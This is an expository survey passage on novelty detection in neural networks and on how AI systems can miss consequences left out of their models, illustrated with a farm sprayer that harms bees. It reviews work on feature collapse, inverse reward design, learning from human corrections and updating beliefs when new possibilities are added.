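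Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that image classifiers therefore flag novel objects mainly because familiar features are absent, and not because the networks detect new ones. The last internal layer of such a classifier contains feature detectors, each with an activation z_j. The network's score for class k, called a logit, is a weighted sum of them:

logit_k = Σ w_kj z_j.

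A novel object usually has fewer of the patterns that these detectors respond to, so the activations are weaker and the largest logit is lower. A low maximum logit is therefore a sign of novelty, even though nothing in the calculation represents the new object. Earlier work had found that this signal performs about as well as more elaborate methods.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Images from those six classes activated about 10 features above a level of 1, while images from the other four activated about 6.

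Those counts do not show whether the missing features belong to the objects or to their backgrounds. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight classes from the PASCAL image collection, including dogs and trains, and held out seven, including cats and buses. They then blurred the object in each picture and left its surroundings sharp. If blurring changed a feature's activation, the feature depended at least partly on the object.

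In the held-out picture with the highest novelty score, the features that respond to an object and count in favour of the predicted class contributed 6.2 less to the logit than they did on average for known objects. Features that respond to something's absence and count against the class lowered the logit by another 1.1, and all other features together lowered it by less than 0.2. Across all 857 held-out pictures, the first group accounted for almost all the variation in the novelty score. The held-out pictures with the lowest novelty scores activated these features more strongly than the average known object did. The score's AUROC was only 0.67.

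The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object will make it look novel. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred known objects with sharp novel ones, the AUROC fell to 0.54. Learning more features should also improve novelty detection. Training on 80 additional classes from the CIFAR-100 collection raised the AUROC for the same kind of task from 0.757 to 0.886, although the novelty score still used only the original ten classes.

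Their remaining prediction was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much those features normally vary. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit scored 0.883 and the Mahalanobis method 0.597. This is weaker support, because the ranking depends on the data. In an audit of seventeen image domains, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis method was the best on average, though it failed badly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

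Dietterich and Guyer compare these networks to kittens that, in a 1970 experiment, spent their first months seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. A kitten that had seen only vertical lines later chased an upright rod but ignored the same rod when someone held it horizontally.

### A familiar scene with something new in it

The hypothesis implies that a network can miss something new when all the usual features are also present. In this invented example, the score for "barley field" is the sum of three activations.

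| Picture | Ears of barley | Straight rows | Green leaves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barley field | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Car park | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Barley field with a hive | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The car park can be detected by its low score. The hive does not affect the score because no feature responds to it. If the hive hid some of the barley, the score would drop slightly, but a parked tractor would have the same effect.

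Dietterich and Guyer expect this failure whenever a picture contains both a familiar and a novel object, and they suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) reviews several methods that now do this. It also cites early work in which object detectors labelled unknown objects as known classes. Separate scoring can help with the hive only if the first step detects the hive as an object.

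Networks can miss a new feature when it is part of an otherwise familiar object. For example, a poisonous mushroom may look almost exactly like an edible one. Lang and colleagues call the resulting confident mistakes the "familiarity trap". They trained networks on 745 bird species and tested them on new species at seven degrees of relatedness, from close relatives to organisms that are not birds. For close relatives, familiarity scores still worked better than disagreement within an ensemble or distance between features. Lang and colleagues tried a training method that discourages features shared by related species, but it improved the AUROC by at most 2%.

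### When training discards the difference

A network may also lose the new feature before it computes any novelty score. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies feature collapse, in which a trained network maps different inputs to the same point in its learned representation. If f is the map from inputs to representations and f(x₁) = f(x₂), then f has grouped the two inputs together, and every novelty score computed from the representation is the same for both.

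In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Nothing in training had required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis method for detecting unfamiliar inputs achieved an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

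Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the cause with two clusters of points on a plane. A network can tell the clusters apart using only each point's position along one line, and training made the network map the whole plane onto such a line. It then mapped a point far from both clusters to the same place as one of them.

This collapse undermines methods that should become uncertain far from the training data. Deep kernel learning applies one such method, a Gaussian process, to the features of a neural network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that the training objective encourages collapse because it includes a penalty that shrinks as the features of different inputs become more alike. One version classified CIFAR-10 images with 93.6% accuracy, but its AUROC for telling them from photographs of house numbers was 0.498, no better than chance. Accuracy does not reveal collapse. In an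 example from *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), networks with and without it performed equally well on test data.

The main remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. For some positive constants L₁ and L₂, every pair of inputs should satisfy

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart in feature space, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compare three ways to impose these bounds.

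| Method | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Penalises features that respond too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input | 3.5 times the running time in one system; accuracy of 94.9%, against 96.2% for an ordinary network |
| Spectral normalisation with residual connections | Limits how far each layer can stretch its input, and adds shortcuts that carry the input past the layer | About 3% more running time; accuracy of 95.6%; no guarantee, because some layers shrink the image |
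| Reversible network | Uses only layers whose effect one can undo | Guarantees the bounds, but needs much more memory and can be hard to train |

With the second method, the AUROC that had been at chance rose to 0.959. The constraint may not account for the whole increase, because the unconstrained version also used an older type of network. An ordinary network of the newer type reached 0.932 without the constraint, and an ensemble of five reached 0.967 but took five times as long to run.

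The bounds also depend on a fixed measure of distance between inputs, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes is hard to choose for complex data. If pictures are compared pixel by pixel, a passing cloud may change a picture of the farm far more than a hive in the corner does. The lower bound then guarantees only a small separation for the hive. This may be why *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the constraint improved results on simple problems but not significantly on more complex tasks. The paper also tested networks that had to reconstruct their inputs from their features, and some features still collapsed completely.

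### Features that the classifier computes but ignores

Sometimes a network's features still reflect what is new about an input, and only the last step discards it. One of Dietterich and Guyer's networks had 384 features and ten classes. Its last step computed a weighted sum of the features, called a logit, for each class. Ten logits can reflect at most ten independent directions of change, so the features can change in at least 374 other independent directions without altering any logit. *GEODE* (2026) describes this part of the feature space as invisible to novelty scores based on logits.

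Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, try to recover some of the ignored information. They point out that each class gives many features a small weight because those features matter only for other classes. An unknown object may activate these features unexpectedly, with little effect on the class's logit. Their method therefore joins the feature values from before and after multiplication by the class's weights into one list. It measures how closely this list matches the average for the predicted class, then multiplies that similarity by a rescaled logit.

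For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for 40 known images and 8.14 for the 40 unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five networks on several sets of unknown images, with thresholds chosen in advance, and COSTARR had the highest accuracy every time. On NINCO, a set built to exclude anything that belongs to an ImageNet class, its accuracy was 0.693 with an older network and 0.788 with a newer one, compared with 0.675 and 0.758 for the next best method.

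The discarded information seems to matter less in the newer network. On a related measure that needs no threshold, a version using only the weighted features scored 0.807 in that network, compared with 0.812 for the full method. In the older network, the scores were 0.365 and 0.699. But the reduced version also chose the class differently, so some of that gap may reflect worse classification of known images. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) likewise finds a persistent but modest gap between what features contain about novelty and what detectors pick up. It retracts an earlier claim that the gap grows as novel inputs become more similar to familiar ones, because the measure of similarity was a novelty score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

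COSTARR extends what a familiarity-based detector can find, but it still relies on features learned from known classes. If the farm's network had also learned to recognise crates, a hive might activate its crate features, and COSTARR could detect that barley fields don't normally activate them. COSTARR can't detect the hive if none of the network's features respond to it.

### Whether detectors measure novelty at all

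Li and colleagues argue more generally that feature-based and logit-based methods don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Feature-based methods measure whether an input's features are far from those in training, and logit-based methods measure whether the network is unsure which known label to choose. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is unsure of the label even though the photograph is ordinary. Logit-based methods could barely distinguish such photographs from novel ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of novel images on average.

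To estimate the best that any feature-based method could do, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on features from both familiar and novel images, though a real detector would not have the novel ones. Even with the largest network, the classifier fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of novel images. They call this shortfall irreducible, which seems too strong because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might separate the images better. Real detectors did even worse, largely because they had no way to identify which features would matter. The best features for detecting one set of novel images were often poor for detecting another.

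A detector can instead model how common each input is and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that a better model of familiar data can make a worse detector. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novel values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly centres the familiar data on a very large negative number ranks larger values as more novel, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. But choosing that error requires already knowing where the novel values lie.

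Adding a class for "anything else" gives the network the catch-all that its list of outputs lacked, but the designer has to fill that class with examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. A related method trains the network to be unsure about a large set of outside images. This improved detection of unfamiliar images on most benchmarks, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, where the network should have stayed confident.

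Benchmark figures can also make detectors seem worse or better than they are. Detectors seem worse when images labelled as novel belong to familiar classes or are ambiguous. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an estimate that 59.5% of the images in one popular "novel" set belong to ImageNet classes, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) finds that many of the most confident misses look like such overlaps or ambiguous cases. Detectors can seem better when they are tuned on images from the same novel dataset that later tests them. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) describes some detectors tuned this way and a reported gain that disappeared when the whole dataset was held out.

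### Agents that predict what they will observe

An agent with a learned world model has another source of evidence, because it predicts what will follow each action and can compare the prediction with what happens. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use this to detect permanent changes in an agent's surroundings. Let z be the agent's internal description of the current moment, h its history, h₀ an empty history and x the latest image. The agent treats the situation as normal as long as

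KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)].

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The left side is the surprise, meaning how much the image changes what the agent predicted from its history. The right side is how much the image would help an agent with no history reach the same description. The alarm sounds when the surprise is larger than the right side, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

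In games and simulated robots where nothing had changed, this method raised false alarms at most 1% of the time. An older method did so 17% to 43% of the time in the Atari games. When Zollicoffer and colleagues made the cars in one game invisible, the agent detected the change almost immediately. But when they changed the damping in a four-legged robot's joints, the method did about as well as chance (AUROC about 0.51) and raised the alarm roughly 90 to 110 steps late. The two other methods they tested also did no better than chance. Perhaps the robot's movements still resembled ones from training.

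An agent can also raise an alarm only because it has not explored enough. In a small maze, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal and counted an alarm as correct if it concerned the goal. Only 49% were correct, partly because the agent raised alarms when it saw the back of a door, which it had never needed to look at. Training it from both sides of the maze raised the figure to 91%.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, use novelty to choose actions. Their simulated robot arm rearranges rope, cloth or small grains. A second network, trained on the same data as the world model, tries to reconstruct each state that the world model predicts, and does this badly for unfamiliar states. The planner then minimises

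distance from the goal + w × total reconstruction error.

The final distance from the goal fell by 7% for grains, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, since they average only five scenes per task and use each task's best weight w. With the weight that worked best for rope, the result for grains was worse than with no novelty penalty.

Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their planner is biased against states it has not encountered. This protects the robot from acting on bad predictions about those states, but also keeps it from testing its predictions.

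### From an unusual input to a missing consequence

Even a perfect novelty detector would not reveal whether the sprayer controller's model leaves out a consequence. If half the controller's training pictures showed clover in flower, another such picture would be familiar, but the model could still omit the bees that spray A kills. The first picture of a foggy field would be new, but the fog may not change what either spray does.

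Whether a model leaves out a consequence can change even when the picture stays the same. If the manufacturer removes the ingredient in spray A that harms bees, the controller's model no longer leaves out that harm, because the harm no longer exists. But the pictures and the training data are the same as before, so a detector that depends only on them gives the same score.

An agent with a world model can do better if the consequence appears in its observations. Dead bees could set off its alarm if the camera recorded them and the learned representation kept them. But if bees had been dying in the same way throughout training, their deaths would not be a surprise.

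Even when an unusual input coincides with a missing consequence, as with the first picture of a hive, the alarm flags only that input. The farmer or the beekeeper would still have to tell the system that the spray kills bees.

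## Consequences that lie outside the system's objective

Harm to the bees is especially hard for the sprayer's controller to detect, because a dead bee changes nothing that the controller predicts or is rewarded for. The tests described so far need an unfamiliar input, a recorded outcome or a reward that depends on the missing consequence. On a farm that records only harvests, the evidence has to come from people, who may correct the controller, penalise it or answer its questions.

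### Why training can discard the bees

Leaving out the bees can even count as good design. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that an agent with limited capacity should learn to predict only what it needs for planning.

To plan, an agent repeatedly calculates

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)].

Here π is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and v is a function that assigns a value to every state. The right-hand side is the reward r the agent expects from its next action in state s, plus the value of the state s′ that follows, discounted by γ. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in the set.

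Suppose the clover is in flower and the controller is considering spray A. In one model of the farm the bees die, and in another they live. Both models predict a 90% chance of a good harvest, which is worth 100, and the controller values the next season at 800 with or without bees. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the value of spraying is 90 + 0.9 × 800 = 810 under both models. Training penalises a model only for getting this value wrong, so it doesn't correct the model in which the bees live, even though that model is false.

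A different function v, equal to 1 when the bees are alive and 0 when they are dead, would distinguish the two models, because the calculation gives 90.9 in one and 90 in the other. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. For a farm with four states (a good or bad harvest, with living or dead bees) and two sprays, four independent functions and the policies "always A" and "always B" would be enough.

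This guarantee helps little with the bees. The functions in such systems mostly estimate the agent's own future reward, and someone would have to think of bees before adding a function about them. The theorem also takes the list of states as given. If the controller's states do not distinguish living bees from dead ones, even a perfect model of those states will omit whether the bees survive.

Value equivalence works well by the usual measures. Grimm and colleagues compared it with maximum likelihood, which trains a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible. In a maze, a catching game and a pole-balancing task, agents that planned with value-equivalent models earned more reward, especially when the models had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle underlies the game-playing program MuZero. A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), presents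 the ability of such models to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage.

### Observing a consequence without recognising it as harm

A model trained to predict everything its camera records would at least make a prediction error when dead bees unexpectedly appeared. But it could learn to predict dead bees perfectly and still choose spray A every time. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, draw this distinction with a robot that may observe the scratch it makes on a wall but have no information that scratches are undesirable.

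"Avoiding Negative Side Effects Due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems" defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and attributes them to models that cover only some aspects of the world. For example, a self-driving car that minimises travel time will drive fast through puddles and may splash pedestrians. In Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house as it kept cleaning. Side effects that stop an agent from finishing its task are easier to identify than those that don't, such as splashing a pedestrian.

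One response is to penalise an agent for any change it makes to the world. Some methods measure how far the agent's actions move the world from a baseline, such as its starting state or what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Others measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. If the controller represented the hives, such a penalty could discourage it from using spray A before anyone had told it that bees matter. But the same penalty might also discourage it from killing aphids, which is the reason for spraying. And if the controller has no representation of bees, the penalty won't include harm to them. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that these methods assume the agent's state representation is sufficient to calculate the change.

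### Corrections that no known objective explains

A person who sees the harm may intervene in a way that no objective the system can represent would explain. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, treated such interventions as a sign that the system's list of objectives is incomplete. They studied a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. The robot's objective is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from the table, and the robot uses each push as evidence about the weights.

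Suppose the person wants the cup farther from her body, but the robot has no feature for that distance. Her push also happens to bring the cup closer to the table. Using a standard learning method, the robot would then infer that she wants the cup near the table and would carry it too low from then on.

Bobu and colleagues check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot measured. If she had wanted the cup lower, she could have pushed straight down. The robot calculates the smallest push u\* that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

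β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push. A high β̂ means the robot's features explain the push well. In a simplified two-dimensional case, a push of 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways gives β̂ = 2/(2 × 0.04) = 25. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways gives β̂ = 2/(2 × 9) ≈ 0.11. The robot measures the same change in height in both cases.

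The robot then adjusts its weights by

change in weights = −α × p × (features of the corrected path − features of the old path),

where α sets the speed of learning and p is the estimated probability that the robot's features can explain the correction. Standard methods in effect set p to 1. If p is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

To find out what values of β̂ to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm to change the cup's height above the table, its distance from them or its angle. They then calculated β̂ for the recorded pushes using different sets of features, so the same push could be explicable in one run and inexplicable in another. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017), and mostly close to zero when it did not. The inexplicable pushes also changed features the robot did have, so a robot that learned from every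 push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

In a second study, another 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature that the person was trying to correct. In those tasks, the new method brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the intended behaviour than the standard method did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not give it the missing feature.

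### When a missing feature looks like noise

The follow-up *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on three features (efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop). For each combination, it estimated how closely the demonstrations fitted that objective, expressed as a value β from 0.01 to 100. If the most probable β is low for every combination, the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

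Twelve people gave demonstrations in four situations.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Fit with the robot's objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low for every objective |
| Keep the cup away from their body, from another starting position | No | High for some demonstrations, low for others |
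| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, reasonably high from all 12 |

The last two situations show how the method can fail. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently concluded that people cared about the laptop. In the table task, the optimal path immediately lowered the cup to just above the table and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked like poor attempts at an objective that the robot did have.

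Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their work is that a robot may explain a person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong objective and treat the rest as noise. This becomes more likely as the number of possible objectives grows. Suppose the farmer overrides the controller whenever the clover is in flower, which is half the time, and the controller has 100 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with clover. If each feature is true on a random half of the days, the chance that at least one matches her overrides exactly over five days is 96%. Over 20 days it is about one in 10,000. A neural network can combine its features in vastly more ways, so it would need far more corrections, and more varied ones, to rule out all its possible objectives.

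The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people behave. If the controller does not register clover, the farmer's choice of spray looks random. The method would produce the same low β whether she had a reason that the controller cannot represent or was careless.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

The designer's stated objective is another source of evidence. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent should interpret its reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt on the way to a target, so her reward function gives no useful guidance on lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava.

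They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment where she tests the robot. The probability that she states a particular reward is then proportional to

exp(c × w · φ̃),

where w is the list of weights in the reward she really intends, φ̃ is the average total of each feature when the robot follows the stated reward in the test environment, and c measures how good she is at designing rewards. If the test environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero. The intended weight on lava could therefore be −10, 0 or 10 without making her stated reward any more or less likely.

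The agent also has to act on this uncertainty. If those three weights are equally likely, their average is zero, and an agent that maximises its average reward will treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent plan for the worst reward function in a sample of plausible ones, so it assigns lava −10 and goes around it.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in small grid worlds. The designer wrote a reward for a world that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then had to cross a world with 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a ready-made indicator for lava. In a harder version, it had only 50 sensor readings from each square, with a different pattern for each terrain. Robots that used the method mostly avoided the lava even in the harder version, because the stated reward didn't settle how the designer's intended reward would rate lava's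 readings. They did less well when the designer based her reward on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as the target and so remove the evidence that the terrain was new.

For this to work, the agent has to represent the new terrain differently from the old, and the possible reward functions have to include one close to the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the second condition would probably fail if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values. With idealised colours, yellow is red plus green, and the rewards they consider are weighted sums of the colour values. If the yellow target is worth 1 and green grass −0.2, red lava must therefore be worth 1.2. Every reward function that fits those two values makes lava the best place to go, so planning for the worst case does not help. *Active Inverse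 Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes only that one can start from a prior over possible rewards and update it, but someone still has to specify which rewards are possible.

A controller that had a feature for dead bees might benefit from this method if its designer had tested it only on fields without clover. Her reward would then carry no information about bees, so planning for the worst case would favour spray B when the controller first met flowering clover. But if bees had died unnoticed during her tests, the method could count the deaths as evidence that she did not mind them, because it assumes that she chose the reward for the behaviour it produced.

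Caution also has a drawback, because an agent that plans for the worst will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such an agent to need to ask the designer questions.

### Learning a penalty, or changing the field

People can also report harm after it happens. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible. The agent dirties a rug because its model omits the box's effect on the rug. It collects feedback, such as penalties or corrections, and learns to predict the penalty in situations where it has received no feedback. It then looks for a plan that minimises the penalty without giving up more than a fixed amount of its main reward, called the slack.

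On the barley farm, the slack the controller needs depends on whether it can detect when the clover is in flower. In the earlier harvest figures, always using spray A earns 90 on average, always using spray B earns 80, and using B only when the clover is in flower earns 85. A controller that can detect the flowering can therefore save all the bees with a slack of 5, while one that cannot needs 10. Saisubramanian and colleagues accordingly list a sufficiently rich state representation as a requirement for learning from feedback.

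Feedback still helps a controller that does not register clover. If the beekeeper imposes a penalty whenever her bees die, the deaths affect a recorded outcome, and the tests for merged cases can then detect them. Timing may be a problem, though, because Saisubramanian and colleagues consider side effects that appear immediately after an action, and a beekeeper might not open her hives until a week after the spraying.

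Their alternative is to change the environment instead of the agent's model. A person watches examples of what the agent does, then makes small changes that prevent the harm without hindering the task. The person might cover the rug, and the farmer might mow the clover before starting the sprayer. This doesn't require the agent to represent the side effects, and it can prevent some that the agent could not have avoided in the original environment. The controller would keep using spray A and would still have no information about bees.

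### Systems that ask

Some systems ask people what matters before risking harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues review work by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh in which an agent first looks for a plan that changes none of the features whose importance is uncertain. If there is no such plan, it asks a person which of these features it may change. A controller with a feature for the hives could ask about them this way.

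More recent methods are designed to identify which questions are worth asking. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, observe that people who teach a robot by demonstration cannot attend to everything at once. Someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright may hold it at nearly the same angle in every demonstration but let its distance from a laptop vary a lot, even though she cares about the laptop. The robot compares each feature's variance with simulated cases in which that feature did or did not influence the behaviour, and picks out the features that the person probably neglected. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

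A feature can vary in the demonstrations because the person neglected it or because she does not care about it. The request is necessary because the demonstrations look the same in both cases. In simulations, targeted requests generally recovered the intended objective faster than requests about randomly chosen features.

Merker and colleagues also tested the explanations on 12 people with a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations raised its score on the intended objective by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. The experimenters ensured that the robot always named the right feature, and told participants all four goals in advance. The study shows that people respond usefully to a specific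 question, but does not test whether a robot can find a consequence that everyone has overlooked.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, make the questions easier to answer. The robot shows two possible movements, and the person picks the one she prefers. Before asking, the robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. The most informative comparisons are then between movements that differ in the neglected features, and the robot tells the person to concentrate on those features. In simulations with few questions, this setup did up to 30.8% better than the standard method. In a user study, the setup and telling people what to concentrate on each improved the result, and they worked better together.

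Both methods begin with a list of candidate features, which may come from an engineer, from training or from a language model given a description of the task. The robot can ask about a listed feature that people have taught badly, but it can't ask about an unlisted one because it can't measure the variance of that feature's values or generate two movements that differ in it. A language model also judges which listed features are irrelevant, so if it wrongly labelled the bees irrelevant, the robot would be unlikely to ask about them.

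The controller could still ask the farmer a more open question, such as whether anything else about the spraying matters to her. If she mentioned the bees, the controller would have no feature for them, and an engineer would have to add one before her answer could affect the choice of spray.

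## How beliefs should change when a new possibility is added

Once an engineer has added the bees or the closed field to the controller's model, the controller needs probabilities for states that it could not represent before. Ordinary Bayesian learning does not supply them, because it handles evidence that rules out states, after which the learner scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. When states are added, the probabilities of the old ones may have to be reduced so that the total stays at one. The best-known rule for doing this, reverse Bayesianism (Karni and Vierø, 2013), keeps the probabilities of the old states in the same proportions to one another.

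### The ratio rule

Adding the closed field takes the controller from four states to nine. Let p₀(s) be the probability of state s before the discovery and p₁(s) its probability afterwards. For any two old states s and s′ that the decision maker thought possible, the rule is

p₁(s)/p₁(s′) = p₀(s)/p₀(s′).

Suppose the controller's beliefs about the four old states are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the five new states together receive 0.2.

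| Harvest with spray A | Harvest with spray B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Good | Bad | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Bad | Good | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Field closed after A, B or both | | no state for it | 0.2 |

Every old probability shrinks by a fifth. If the controller later learned that nobody can close the field, ordinary updating would remove the new states and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.8, which restores their original values. This is why the rule has "reverse" in its name.

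The rule follows from assumptions about choice. The decision maker must maximise expected utility in the ordinary way, both before and after the discovery. She can rank all acts consistently, and no consequence is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. Mixing two acts with the same third act does not change which she prefers. A better prize in a state she thinks possible makes an act better, and she prefers some acts to others.

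Two further axioms connect her choices before and after the discovery. Under *invariant risk preferences*, the discovery does not change how she ranks lotteries with known odds over the old consequences. Under *awareness consistency*, if two acts have the same results as each other in every new state, she ranks them as she did before. Adam Dominiak and Gerelt Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that the first of these follows from the other axioms, so only awareness consistency needs to be added.

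For example, one bet might pay 30 units of utility if both sprays would give a good harvest, while another pays 40 if only spray A would. Before the discovery, both are worth 12 (0.4 × 30 and 0.3 × 40), so she is indifferent between them. Neither bet pays anything in the new states, so she must still be indifferent after the discovery. This is possible only if the two probabilities keep their ratio of four to three.

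Discovering a new act instead splits each old state in two. If a third spray, C, is added and there are still two kinds of harvest, the four old states become four pairs, each with one state in which C gives a good harvest and one in which it gives a bad one. Karni and Vierø apply the ratio rule to the pairs. Since the four pairs cover every possibility, they keep their old totals of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The theorem does not determine how each total divides between C succeeding and C failing.

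Adding the bees also splits the old states, although it involves no new act. The same reasoning would leave the odds of each harvest unchanged and give no estimate of how likely spray A is to kill bees. But the axioms need more care here, because they treat "good harvest" as a complete consequence with a fixed value, and adding the bees shows that it was not one. In the example using Savage's formula for small worlds, a person's choices implied a probability of 0.375 for a wet spring when her real probability was 0.5. If she came to distinguish the finer consequences, her choices would imply 0.5, and the ratio of wet to dry would change from 3:5 to 1:1, although she had learned nothing about the weather.

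### What the ratios leave open

Karni and Vierø's theory starts after a discovery and does not model what brings it about, so the controller could satisfy every axiom and never discover anything. They also acknowledge that the theory does not predict how probable the new states are. They point out that standard Bayesian theory does not explain where a person's initial probabilities come from either. That is a fair reply for a single discovery, but a standard Bayesian faces this problem only once, while here it arises with every new possibility.

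Both the amount of new probability and where it goes matter. Suppose a good harvest is worth 100 and a bad harvest or a closed field is worth nothing. Each row below follows the ratio rule exactly and gives the new states a probability of 0.2.

| Which spray can close the field | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (before the discovery) | 70 | 60 |
| Only A, whatever B would have done | 56 | 60 |
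| Only B, whatever A would have done | 70 | 48 |
| Both, always together | 56 | 48 |

The controller should switch to B in one case and stay with A in the others, but the ratio rule does not determine which case applies. Chambers and Hayashi made a similar general criticism in 2018, arguing that after the discovery of a new consequence, the theory makes no unique prediction about choices among the available acts.

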